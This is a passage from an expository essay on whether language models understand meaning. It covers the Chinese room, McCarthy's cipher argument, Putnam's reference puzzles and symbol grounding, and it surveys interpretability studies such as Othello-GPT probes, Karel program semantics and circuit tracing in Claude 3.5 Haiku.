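where N is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce and C is the number of bits needed to describe it. Two outputs are independent if knowing one gives no help in predicting the other.

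A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about seven bits each, so its density is 6.6/700, or about 0.01. A table for all numbers up to a hundred has a density of about 0.0001, because it is far larger but can do only a little more. The school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits, including the small table. Its density is about 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and 8 for thousand-digit numbers. It keeps rising with longer numbers because the method stays the same while the number of products grows. A version of Block's machine for conversations of 100 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000, would have a density of around 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

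Choi gives less weight to the score at any one size than to how the score changes with size. In his account, a system knows a domain, such as multiplication, if its description stays fixed while the number of independent outputs grows without limit, and it memorises if its description has to grow with its outputs. He counts both human brains and language models as knowing in this sense.

This measure captures the difference between the two men in Levesque's room better than size alone does. It also suggests a sensible experiment in which people ask questions too large or unusual for the answers to have been stored. But the measure doesn't reliably distinguish intelligence from mere variety. Choi concedes that a source of truly random symbols technically meets his criterion. A program that just repeated whatever people typed would seem to meet it too, because it is short and can produce as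 many independent outputs as it receives inputs.

An actual chatbot raises the same problem. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. Block says it needs only two hundred lines of code. If someone mentions that their boyfriend made them come to the session, the program can save the phrase and later ask whether the current topic is related to it. Because it can build replies from whatever people tell it, it has no fixed stock of sentences. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, even though it did not work by understanding what people said.

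Choi answers that outputs must also be correct, but he keeps correctness out of the formula and leaves it to the domain or to an evaluator. Correctness is easy to judge in arithmetic. In Chinese conversation, the evaluator would presumably be somebody who understands Chinese, and the answers from Searle's room already satisfy that person.

Choi also argues directly that the rule book in the room can't be a table. A Chinese speaker can ask about any of infinitely many sums, so a finite book must contain a method of calculation. This argument is weaker than Levesque's, because nobody can ask about infinitely many sums in a conversation of limited length, and a native speaker asked to add two numbers of a thousand digits each might reasonably refuse. The table would be finite but impossibly large, which is enough to make the point without relying on infinity.

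Choi claims to refute Searle's third axiom, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, in any domain where someone can specify which outputs are correct. He defines meaning in such a domain as the choice and ordering of operations that yields correct outputs. The refutation follows quickly from that definition, but Searle rejects the definition. Choi calls his view a competing frame rather than a refutation on Searle's own terms, and leaves understanding to later work.

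### Searle's rule book was never a table

Searle aimed his argument at every program, including compact ones, which is a difficulty for all these arguments. His original example, SAM, was not a lookup table, since it worked out answers that nobody had typed in. The man in the room could follow a short, clever set of rules more easily than a giant table, but he still wouldn't know what the symbols meant.

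Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, writes that a program's syntax "does not by itself guarantee the presence of mental contents". If he is right, this applies to compact programs as well as lookup tables. Critics can still reply that the Chinese room is persuasive partly because readers picture a lookup table, but this weakens the thought experiment and does not show that the third axiom is false.

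A program of 10¹³ bits can't hold a separate reply for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ conversations, so if it replies sensibly to almost any of them, it must use the same parts to handle many different remarks. This argument relies only on counting, not on a theory of the mind. The shared parts might represent people, places and causes, or they might be an enormous collection of tricks like Weizenbaum's, and researchers have to look inside the program to find out.

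Even a perfectly general method could leave the man ignorant of what its symbols mean. Levesque remarks that his pamphlet would work just as well in symbols that look nothing like digits, so the man could learn it without ever having heard of numbers. According to Levesque, he would then know how to add without knowing that he was adding, just as Bob may speak French, Alice's first language, without knowing that it is hers. But Bob knows what the French words mean and is missing only a fact about Alice, while the man doesn't know that his symbols stand for numbers.

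## Whether richer structure fixes what symbols mean

Levesque's man can add without knowing that his symbols stand for numbers. Searle makes the more general claim that neither symbols nor the rules for moving them around settle what the symbols stand for. He imagines that the man in the Chinese room starts treating the symbols as chess moves, while someone looking in through the window takes them to be predictions about the stock market. Searle asks whether the room is now producing Chinese thoughts, chess thoughts or both. He answers that the symbols have no meaning of their own and that people can interpret them in as many ways as they like.

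This is his main argument for calling the third axiom a logical truth. To answer it, someone who thinks scale could produce understanding has to show that some feature of large or complicated systems rules out the rival interpretations.

### McCarthy's challenge

McCarthy (1989), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, replied that Searle had accidentally made a testable claim. Suppose a Chinese sentence contains the character for "dog", and somebody reads the sentence as a share tip in which that character means IBM. They might find meanings for the other characters that make sense of the tip. But the next time the dog character appears, it must still mean IBM, and the reading of the first sentence has already restricted what many of the other characters can mean. McCarthy thought the alternative reading would fail very soon.

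He challenged Searle to take a page of conversation from a Chinese novel and devise a language in which the same page is a stock-market prediction. In another draft, he suggested starting with a Chinese-English dictionary and changing its entries until a whole chapter meant something quite different but still made sense. He expected Searle would be able to change only words that occurred a few times.

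McCarthy admitted that a suitable language must exist. But its description would almost certainly be as long as the text and have to grow as the conversation went on, so nobody could learn it. He added that children could not learn their first language if everything they heard and saw had many equally good interpretations.

Searle is right if any assignment of meanings, however contrived, counts as an interpretation, but McCarthy is right if an interpretation must be much simpler than the text it interprets.

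### How much text fixes a message

Code-breaking offers a way to quantify this. In a simple substitution cipher, the writer replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, using the same replacement every time. The list of replacements is the key. There are 26!, or about 4×10²⁶, possible keys, so specifying one takes log₂ 26! ≈ 88.4 bits.

In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much enciphered text a code-breaker needs before only one key gives a sensible message. He called this amount the unicity distance:

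unicity distance = key entropy / redundancy per letter

The key entropy is the number of bits needed to specify the key, if all keys are equally likely. The redundancy is the part of each letter's information that a reader could have predicted from the letters around it. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, which leaves a redundancy of 3.2 bits. The unicity distance is therefore

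88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

Each new letter of ciphertext cuts the number of keys that still give sensible English by a factor of about nine (2^3.2). After 28 letters, about one key is left. After 40, the chance that any wrong key still works is roughly one in 800 billion.

The exact figure depends on the estimates used. McCarthy puts the information in English at one bit per letter, which gives 24 letters by this formula, though he quotes 20. *Information Theory* (2005), a set of course notes, arrives at 22 by allowing for short messages that don't use the whole alphabet. Shannon estimated 27. He reported that messages of 30 letters nearly always had a single solution, while it was usually easy to find several for messages of 20.

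Redundancy matters more than length. If every letter in a language were equally likely and independent of its neighbours, the redundancy would be zero, and a code-breaker with a million letters would be no closer to the key than one with ten. A long enough key has a similar effect. Shannon showed that a random key as long as the message can hide it perfectly, because for every possible message of that length, some key turns the cipher text into it. This is the mathematics behind McCarthy's unlearnable language. Someone who may use a dictionary as long as the Chinese conversation can always read it as a conversation about the stock market.

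But solving a cipher recovers the text without explaining what it means. A short program can solve a substitution cipher using only how often English letters occur together, and few people would say that the program understands the message. A human code-breaker understands it because they already know English.

McCarthy tried to extend the argument from texts to minds. Suppose a scientist inspects the memory of a program that converses in Chinese. She matches some of its states to Chinese characters, others to statements about the world and others to goals, and she assumes that the program does what it believes will achieve its goals. McCarthy thought that if this explained most of what the program did, finding a very different set of beliefs and goals that explained it equally well would be about as likely as all the air in a room collecting at one end. He could not challenge anyone to find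 such a set in 1989, because no program could hold a sensible general conversation. He considered it optional to say that the program "really has" the beliefs, and remarked that we have no better evidence that Searle knows English.

### Translating without a dictionary

McCarthy also guessed that a linguist with only a Chinese novel could work out most of the words in a year or two. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) studied when translation is possible without translated examples. They were interested in translating whale calls.

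The method starts with a set of candidate translators, one of which is correct, and an estimate of how plausible any English text is. It picks the candidate whose translations are the most plausible overall. A language model can supply the estimates. GPT-3, an early one, rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times as likely as the same sentence with "father". A candidate that wrongly translated "reef" as "ocean basin" would eventually produce implausible sentences about sea turtles in the ocean depths, which would lower its score. Similarly, the reader who took "dog" to mean IBM would run into sentences that made little sense.

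Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences: *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. Someone who knows no Welsh has four English sentences to compare them with:

- Sharks eat salmon.
- Salmon eat herring.
- Sharks eat sharks.
- Herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals).

*Bwytaodd* appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* means shark. Sharks otherwise eat only salmon, so *eog* means salmon, and *bennog* must then be herring. The sentence about cannibal sharks is needed to settle all three words, because without it the three animals could also be salmon, herring and mysidacea.

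In the general version of this puzzle, each language is a web of facts connecting pairs of words. With a probability of at least 99 percent, the share of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is no more than a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

where n is the number of words in English, r the number in the other language, m the number of sentences the translator has to learn from, d the average number of facts connected to each word, and α the agreement between the two webs, from 0 to 1. Collecting more sentences shrinks only the second term. The first stays the same however much anyone collects, and falls only if words have more connections or the two webs agree more closely. In this model, complexity does help to fix what words mean, and it does something that a larger quantity of text cannot.

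A second model assumes no grammar, only that both languages leave out some of the same nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". In this model, the translator's description must be short compared with the size of the language, a requirement close to McCarthy's condition on dictionaries.

Goldwasser and colleagues checked these results only on artificial languages, one of which had nine words. They also point out that two beings might talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

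Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated embeddings between real neural networks. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a network assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Two networks usually give the same text completely different numbers. For each pair of networks, Jha and colleagues trained a translator on a million embeddings from each, with no text embedded by both. The training rewarded translations that resembled the second network's own embeddings, kept the right distances from one another, and returned to their starting point when translated back.

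They then gave the translator batches of 8,192 new texts and counted how often its output was closer to the second network's embedding of the same text than to its embedding of any other text in the batch. This happened 82 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the pair of networks. Guessing would succeed about once in 8,192 tries. Some networks shared a basic design, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation, but the range was also 82 to 100 percent for pairs with different designs.

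The translators did much worse in some conditions. On medical records, the success rate for networks of different designs ranged from 1 to 60 percent. With a network trained partly on images, it ranged from 0 to 72 percent. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. For one pair, success rose from 1 percent with 10,000 embeddings from the first network to 81 percent with 50,000. That resembles a unicity distance, but the smaller sample may have contained enough information for a better method to succeed. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses simpler, linear transformations for the same kind of matching.

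The translator could not work if networks arranged texts arbitrarily. Jha and colleagues take its success as support for the conjecture that networks converge on similar representations, though whether larger networks converge more is a separate question. Its success is also good evidence that the inner states of such networks do not fit every interpretation equally well. But the translator only matches one set of numbers to another, and if neither set means anything, even a perfect match would not give them meaning.

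### Putnam's shuffle

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no amount of structure can fix reference, the relation between a word and the things it picks out. If we shuffled all the objects in the world and changed what every word picks out to match, every true sentence would stay true. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* gives an example in which the word "cat" might apply to cherries instead of cats.

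The Welsh sentences can show how this works. Let *siarc* mean herring, *eog* sharks and *bennog* salmon. Let *bwytaodd* stand for a relation that holds only from herring to herring, from sharks to salmon, and from herring to sharks. All three sentences are then true. The relation is definite, though it isn't eating or anything else that people have a word for. Adding more Welsh sentences wouldn't expose the mistake, because a longer list of pairs would make those true as well.

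Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem because their translators have to produce English, in which "eat" already means eating. More facts narrow down what the names can refer to only if the relations have fixed meanings and can't be reinterpreted along with the names. Richer structure can therefore carry meaning from one language to another, but Putnam's argument gives a strong reason to doubt that it can give meaning to symbols that have none.

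*Putnam's Paradox* (van Fraassen, 1997) discusses a solution from David Lewis, who held that some classes of things are natural and others arbitrary. Sharks are a natural class, and eating is presumably a more natural relation than my peculiar list of pairs. On this view, an interpretation that uses natural classes is better than one that doesn't, regardless of what anyone thinks. This would justify McCarthy's preference for simple dictionaries, but it relies on a fact about the world as well as on the structure of the symbols.

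Others answer that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that this just adds a sentence about causes to the theory, and that what "cause" refers to can be shuffled too. His critics say that the causes themselves, not sentences about them, fix the reference. That seems a good answer, but it also relies on something other than structure.

Putnam meant his argument as an objection to metaphysical realism, the view that the world is as it is independently of how we describe it. He accepted that people know whether they are talking about cats or cherries. His argument applies to brains as much as to computers. If people can refer to cats, something besides structure makes this possible, and the argument doesn't show that a program must lack it.

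### The wall that runs a word processor

Searle later went further and argued that interpretation determines even whether something is running a program. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, describes Searle's claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar. In 1988 Putnam had offered a proof of a similar claim, that every ordinary physical system realises every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them.

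Suppose a machine is meant to go through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can number its states in those four seconds 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we define A as "1 or 3" and B as "2 or 4", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. If that is all it takes to run a program, a rock runs the largest language model as well as it runs SAM, and running a particular program can't set one system apart from another.

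Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that implementing a program takes more than matching one run of it, which is all the rock does. A real implementation must also support counterfactuals, meaning that if the machine had started in another state or received another input, it would have gone on to whatever state the program requires. Ned Block gives the same answer. If someone using Wordstar had typed a different letter, nothing in Searle's wall would have changed accordingly.

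This requirement becomes stricter as programs get more complicated. A machine with 1,000 memory cells, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹, and each must lead to the correct next state. Chalmers also requires the parts of a complex state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. A rock might behave like a two-state machine by luck, but anything that met these conditions for 1,000 cells would be a computer.

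In the forum post *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, Petroncini thinks the counterfactual answer overlooks a more obvious fault in Putnam's scheme. Putnam can't say which states of the rock count as A until he knows what the machine did, whereas engineers decide which voltages in a processor count as 1 before anyone runs a program on it. Whoever writes Putnam's definitions has therefore put the whole computation into them, much as a cipher key as long as the message can hold all of the message's content.

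The computer scientist Mark Bishop still objects. His *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) defends the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system reproduces the sequence of states in a particular run of a machine. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a conscious experience depends only on what actually happens at the time. Maudlin's Olympia, whose idle machinery seemed unable to affect a toothache, raises the same problem. It is less serious for understanding, which Maudlin thought was more of a disposition than consciousness is.

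Chalmers and Block therefore have the stronger argument about which programs a thing is running, but their answer does not settle whether a program's symbols stand for chess moves. For example, suppose an electronic gate gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if high means "true", but "or" if high means "false". Both readings fit everything the gate does or would do. So even if a running program has real causes and effects, which was the issue in Searle's dilemma about hardware, they can be interpreted in more than one way.

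### An octopus and a thermostat

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this gap the symbol-grounding problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares a system that defines its symbols only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese. The symbols must eventually connect to something outside language, such as perception or action.

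Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on two desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually takes the place of one of the islanders. It can make convincing small talk. But when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has no experience of what the words refer to. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, however large it becomes.

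The story combines two separate claims. The first is that the octopus will eventually say something useless. As a prediction about systems trained mainly on text, this has failed, at least for questions like the one about bears, which language models now answer sensibly. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, and more text makes up for much of what it lacked. The second claim is that the octopus would not know what its words meant even if its advice were good. Better advice doesn't refute this claim, which already allows for good advice, just as Searle's argument allows for fluent Chinese.

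Grounding also does not require direct experience of everything a word refers to. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that some people blind from birth understand verbs about seeing as accurately as sighted people do. But those people touch, hear and move about in the world that the verbs describe, while the octopus receives only the signals sent through the cable.

In 1981 Daniel Dennett described a way for grounding and complexity to work together. He began with a thermostat, which has no concept of heat or boilers. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to different equipment. So we can fairly credit it only with believing that something is too much this or too much that, not that the room is too cold or the boiler is off.

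Dennett then gives the device an eye that can see people huddled and shivering, an ear to hear them complain, and enough geography to work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the boiler's fuel, finds the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing. With each addition, the device would suit fewer other jobs. If someone moved it to a train, it would sense the change and behave differently. Eventually only one interpretation of its states works in practice, though others always remain possible in principle, and Dennett says that the device then has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He sees no magic moment when it acquires them, and he thinks a thermostat differs from a person only in degree, though enormously.

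Dennett cites McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking, and both think that complexity rules out rival interpretations. But most of what Dennett adds to the thermostat connects it to its surroundings. He says its belief is about this boiler, and not another exactly like it, because the thermostat is fastened to this one. On his account, a thermostat with no eye, ear or boiler would gain little from a much larger program.

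Searle had already considered a computer with cameras and limbs. He imagined the man from the Chinese room inside a robot, where some of the symbols come from a camera and others move the robot's arms. The man doesn't know this, so to him they are just more symbols. As with the memorised rule book, this shows that the man learns nothing, but leaves open whether the robot does. It does show that adding more symbols is not enough to connect a symbol to the world, so if the camera makes a difference, it is because of what is in front of it.

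### Theories of where meaning comes from

Whether complexity could matter depends on which theory of meaning is right. Internalists think what a thought is about depends only on what goes on inside the thinker. Externalists think it also depends on the thinker's surroundings or history.

The conceptual role view is the internalist theory most favourable to programs. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill defend it for language models, arguing that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives justice, prime numbers or quarks, and a reader can learn from text how those ideas relate to one another. Language models do represent words in relation to other words. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) notes that they represent "play" differently in "the children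 play" and "theatrical play". He also thinks that networks of simple parts must reach a critical size to work, partly because information takes up room. The conceptual role view works best for mathematics, where relations may be all there is to know, and is weakest for words like "lobster", because Putnam's shuffle changes what concepts refer to while keeping every relation between them.

Searle is an internalist too, but he thinks the biological processes in the brain give thoughts their content, and that relations between symbols don't.

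In the best-known argument for externalism, Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical makeup. A person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth may be alike inside in every way that matters to their thinking, yet they refer to different liquids when they say "water". If that is right, nothing added inside a system can completely fix what its words refer to.

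One externalist theory explains meaning by causes. *Robot Intentionality IV*, a set of course notes, describes the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of a compass. The needle's position depends on the direction of magnetic north, so even in this simple device, the position is in a weak sense about magnetic north. A causal theorist has to explain how a thought can be mistaken, because when a nearby magnet pulls the needle aside, the needle seems to indicate the magnet rather than indicate north wrongly. Complexity may help, because a system with several ways of detecting the same thing can check one against another.

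Another externalist theory holds that what a speaker's words refer to can depend on other people. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he meant different trees by the two words because experts in his community could tell them apart. In the same way, we can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having encountered either. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference from the community whose writing they learn from. But a parrot that repeats "Peano" doesn't refer to him, so Mandelkern and Linzen need to say what a system must do to count as using a word and not merely copying it.

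| Theory | Could added complexity matter? | What else would be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role (internalist) | Yes. More connections give each concept a more specific role | Something to tie the whole web of concepts to one set of things |
| Searle's biological view (internalist) | Not in a program | Causal powers equal to the brain's |
| Causal links (externalist) | Yes, for making finer distinctions and noticing errors | The right causal connection to the things in question |
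| Community (externalist) | Yes, up to what it takes to use words as others do | A connection to the community that counts as using its words |
| Dennett's interpretation (partly both) | Yes. It eliminates rival interpretations | Senses, actions and a place in the world |

Only the conceptual role view comes close to implying that a large enough program would understand because of its structure alone. Externalist theories are more favorable to language models than they may seem, because text connects these models to the world. People who were frightened by bears wrote about them, and their writing shaped the model's parameters. A causal theorist has to decide whether a chain through so many writers is enough for the model's word "bear" to refer to bears. We accept such a chain when someone who has never left the city reads about bears, but that reader can also draw on having seen dogs and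 felt afraid.

Language models that control other software have shorter chains. An agent, a model that can act and observe the results, may delete a file and then fail to open it, so its use of "delete" has consequences it can detect. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that this feedback mostly arrives as text and changes the model's parameters only if developers use it for further training. The book identifies no test of whether acting in this way changes how a model represents what its words mean.

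## Looking inside language models for representations of the world

Researchers can examine the numbers a language model calculates while producing a reply to find out whether it represents people, places and causes or relies on a collection of tricks. These numbers correspond to the man's scratch paper in the Chinese room, the contents of which Searle never describes.

### Probes and interventions

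A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it turns every word-piece into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple decoder that researchers train to read some fact from these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each activation x by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means the fact holds. Researchers fit the weights and the constant b on examples where they already know the answer, then test the probe on new examples. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, which can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

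A successful probe proves little by itself. If the probe is powerful, it may work out the fact instead of finding it already worked out. Or the fact may be so obvious from the text that almost any decoder could spot it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this second problem by comparing each probe with a floor, the best score that a simple description of the input allows, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows:

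share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One set of published probes predicted a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social status from the model's activations with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. Garg found that a program that used only short sequences of text from the conversations scored 92 to 98 percent. The conversations were role-plays designed to reveal these attributes, so the probes' high scores don't show whether the model represents its users.

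Probes for truth did better. After training on statements that compare two numbers, they distinguished true from false statements about Spanish translations with 97 percent accuracy. A decoder given only the wording scored 49 percent, no better than guessing.

Even then, the model may not use the information the probe reads. A detective might work out from the coffee stains on the man's scratch paper how long he had been at his desk, but the stains don't affect his answers. Researchers use an intervention to test whether the model uses the information. They change the activations so that the probe reads a different fact, let the model continue, and check whether its output changes as it should if that fact were true.

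Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss two further requirements for a state to count as a representation. It must help explain why the model succeeds at its task, and it must be able to be wrong. They explain error by arguing that training selects inner states for what they do, which gives those states a function they can fail to perform. For example, if training has shaped a state to track bridges and a ferry activates it, the state is in error. A critic could object that training rewards only text prediction, so a state that helps with prediction has performed its function even when it is false. But the same objection applies to brains, since evolution rewards only survival and reproduction.

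### A network that tracks an Othello board

In the board game Othello, a player puts a disc on an empty square to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has on the board. The trapped discs then change colour. A record of the game lists only the squares the players chose, so a reader has to follow all the captures to know a disc's current colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such records. Its vocabulary was 60 symbols, one for each square that players can fill. They didn't give it the rules or tell it which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. A copy trained on games that left out one of the four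 possible opening moves still made illegal choices only 0.02 percent of the time, which memorising whole games can't explain.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20.4 percent of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27 percent for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7 percent wrong at the best layer, against about 25 percent for an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that a nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself. The comparison with the untrained network partly addresses this concern, because that network's activations also carry some information about the moves, and the same kind of probe could not recover the board from them. But training might only have put the record of moves into a form that makes the board easier for the probe to compute.

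Li and colleagues got stronger evidence by intervening on the activations, altering them until the probe's reading of one square changed, for example from black to white. They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that can't, and compared the moves the network then predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per possible position and 0.06 per impossible one. Without the intervention, the figures were 2.68 and 2.59. The network had not been trained on the impossible positions, so it must have been using something like a board.

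Li later compared the network to a crow that hears, through a window, two friends calling out their Othello moves, and starts to call out legal moves too. The friends find two kinds of seed on the crow's perch, laid out like the pieces in their current game. They rearrange a few seeds, and the crow's next call is legal only on the rearranged board. Most people would then stop thinking that the crow was just repeating sounds.

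*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed most of the worry about powerful probes. Nanda and colleagues guessed that the network labels discs as "mine" or "yours", according to whose turn it is, instead of as black or white. A probe has to reverse its reading at every other move to recover the colour from such labels, and a linear probe can't do that because it only adds up activations. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" or "empty" classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly. The intervention also became simpler, because adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations was enough to flip a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors afterwards, or to erase one, with an average of 0.02.

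In October 2026, Garg compared these results with a baseline decoder that knew who had placed each disc but ignored all captures. When squares were labeled mine, yours or empty, the baseline scored 81 percent. The linear probe scored 99 percent, which was 92 percent of the possible improvement over the baseline. The linear probe for black and white scored 74 percent, below the baseline of 80 percent for those labels, so its score was not evidence that the model represented the board.

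The finding also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report matching the models' inner states to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy, without labelled examples, and finding that the models had learned similar features of the board.

The usual summary of how the network works, given in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), is that it updates its internal board and then uses that board to find legal moves, but this is too simple for the second half of a game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right. It may be using shortcuts, since few squares are empty by then and many of them are legal. Altering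 the internal board late in the game still changed the moves as expected, with only 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

### Reading the state of a robot from a program

Othello moves have no meaning outside the game. Computer programs are a little closer to language, because each instruction means something definite. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) used Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up markers.

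Researchers trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs that change a grid, each six to ten instructions long. The training text introduced each program with five examples of the grid before and after it ran, but never showed the grid between instructions. The model learned to write programs that turn one grid into another, and by the end of training 92.4 percent of them worked.

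After each instruction the model wrote, Jin and Rinard probed it to try to read where the robot would be relative to its start, which way it would be facing and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. They combined the three accuracies into a single score, which was 63.2 out of 100 for a linear probe and 82.3 for the most powerful of their three probes. In the second half of training, these scores rose almost in step with the share of the model's programs that worked.

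The model may have stored only a list of the instructions, and the probe may have learned what they do. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the instructions mean without changing the model. In one version, they swapped left and right. In the other, every instruction did something different, so that "turn right", for instance, moved the robot forward. They then trained new probes on the same activations to read the robot's state under the changed meanings. If the activations held only a list of instructions, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones.

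| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Small network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Larger network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The scores fell every time, so the activations do favour the original meanings. This is a clever control, and it deserves wider use. But the falls for the most powerful probe are small. It could still read 76 points' worth of a meaning that the model had never encountered, which suggests that much of its original 82 was its own work. (It could also have translated from the original meanings, which would be easiest when only left and right had changed places.)

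Jin and Rinard also found signs that the model represents what the robot will do next, but the evidence is thin. The most powerful probe scored 77.3 for the robot's state two instructions ahead, while assuming that nothing would change scored 75.6, and the weaker probes scored below 75.6. The researchers also did not alter the model's activations to see whether it would write a different program. They have good evidence that the model carries information about the robot, but only the link between that information and the model's success in training suggests that the model uses it.

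### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic looked for intermediate steps in a full-sized language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model could have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or simply learned to put "Austin" after sentences that mention Dallas and capitals.

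To find out, the researchers trained a substitute for parts of the model. Its units, called features, are easier to interpret than single activations because few are active at once and each tends to respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers traced which features affected which others for this one sentence. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make the answer "Austin" more likely.

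They then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and put in California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for other places produced those places' capitals. The Texas features therefore act as a middle step, and the later part of the process works for states in general.

But the tracing also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas. The model seems to reason and rely on association at the same time, and we can't tell from a correct answer how much each contributed. The substitute also reproduces the original model imperfectly, and the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only a minority of the sentences they tried.

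The same study found that Claude plans rhymes. Before it wrote the second line of a couplet, features for a possible last word were already active, and suppressing them made the model end the line with a different word. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites this as evidence against the view that a system trained to predict the next word can look only one word ahead.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

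A model can predict accurately without using the representation that a scientist would expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of each planet's next position accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

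F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the network some further training, this time to predict the force. Someone who had been using Newton's law all along would need very few examples. The network's predictions were poor. The researchers then used software that searches for the formula that best fits a set of predictions, and applied it to five different samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One of them was

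F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't mention distance at all. When they repeated the exercise with a model that received the true masses, positions and speeds, the software found Newton's law every time, so the fault did not lie in the method of searching.

They ran a similar test on Othello. They assigned a random 0 or 1 to each board position, trained a network further on 100 examples, and examined its predictions for the rest. If a network's predictions depend on the board, it should treat two different sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same board, and often differently when they don't. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of the same general type as Othello-GPT, trained on Othello games, scored 0.703 for treating the same boards alike. An otherwise identical network that was not first trained on Othello games scored 0.708. For telling different boards apart, the network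 trained on Othello games scored 0.624 and the other scored 0.843.

Vafa and colleagues think the networks were grouping together boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained some of the networks to output the full board, the networks often got the colours of discs wrong but recovered "enough of" the board to give exactly the right set of legal moves.

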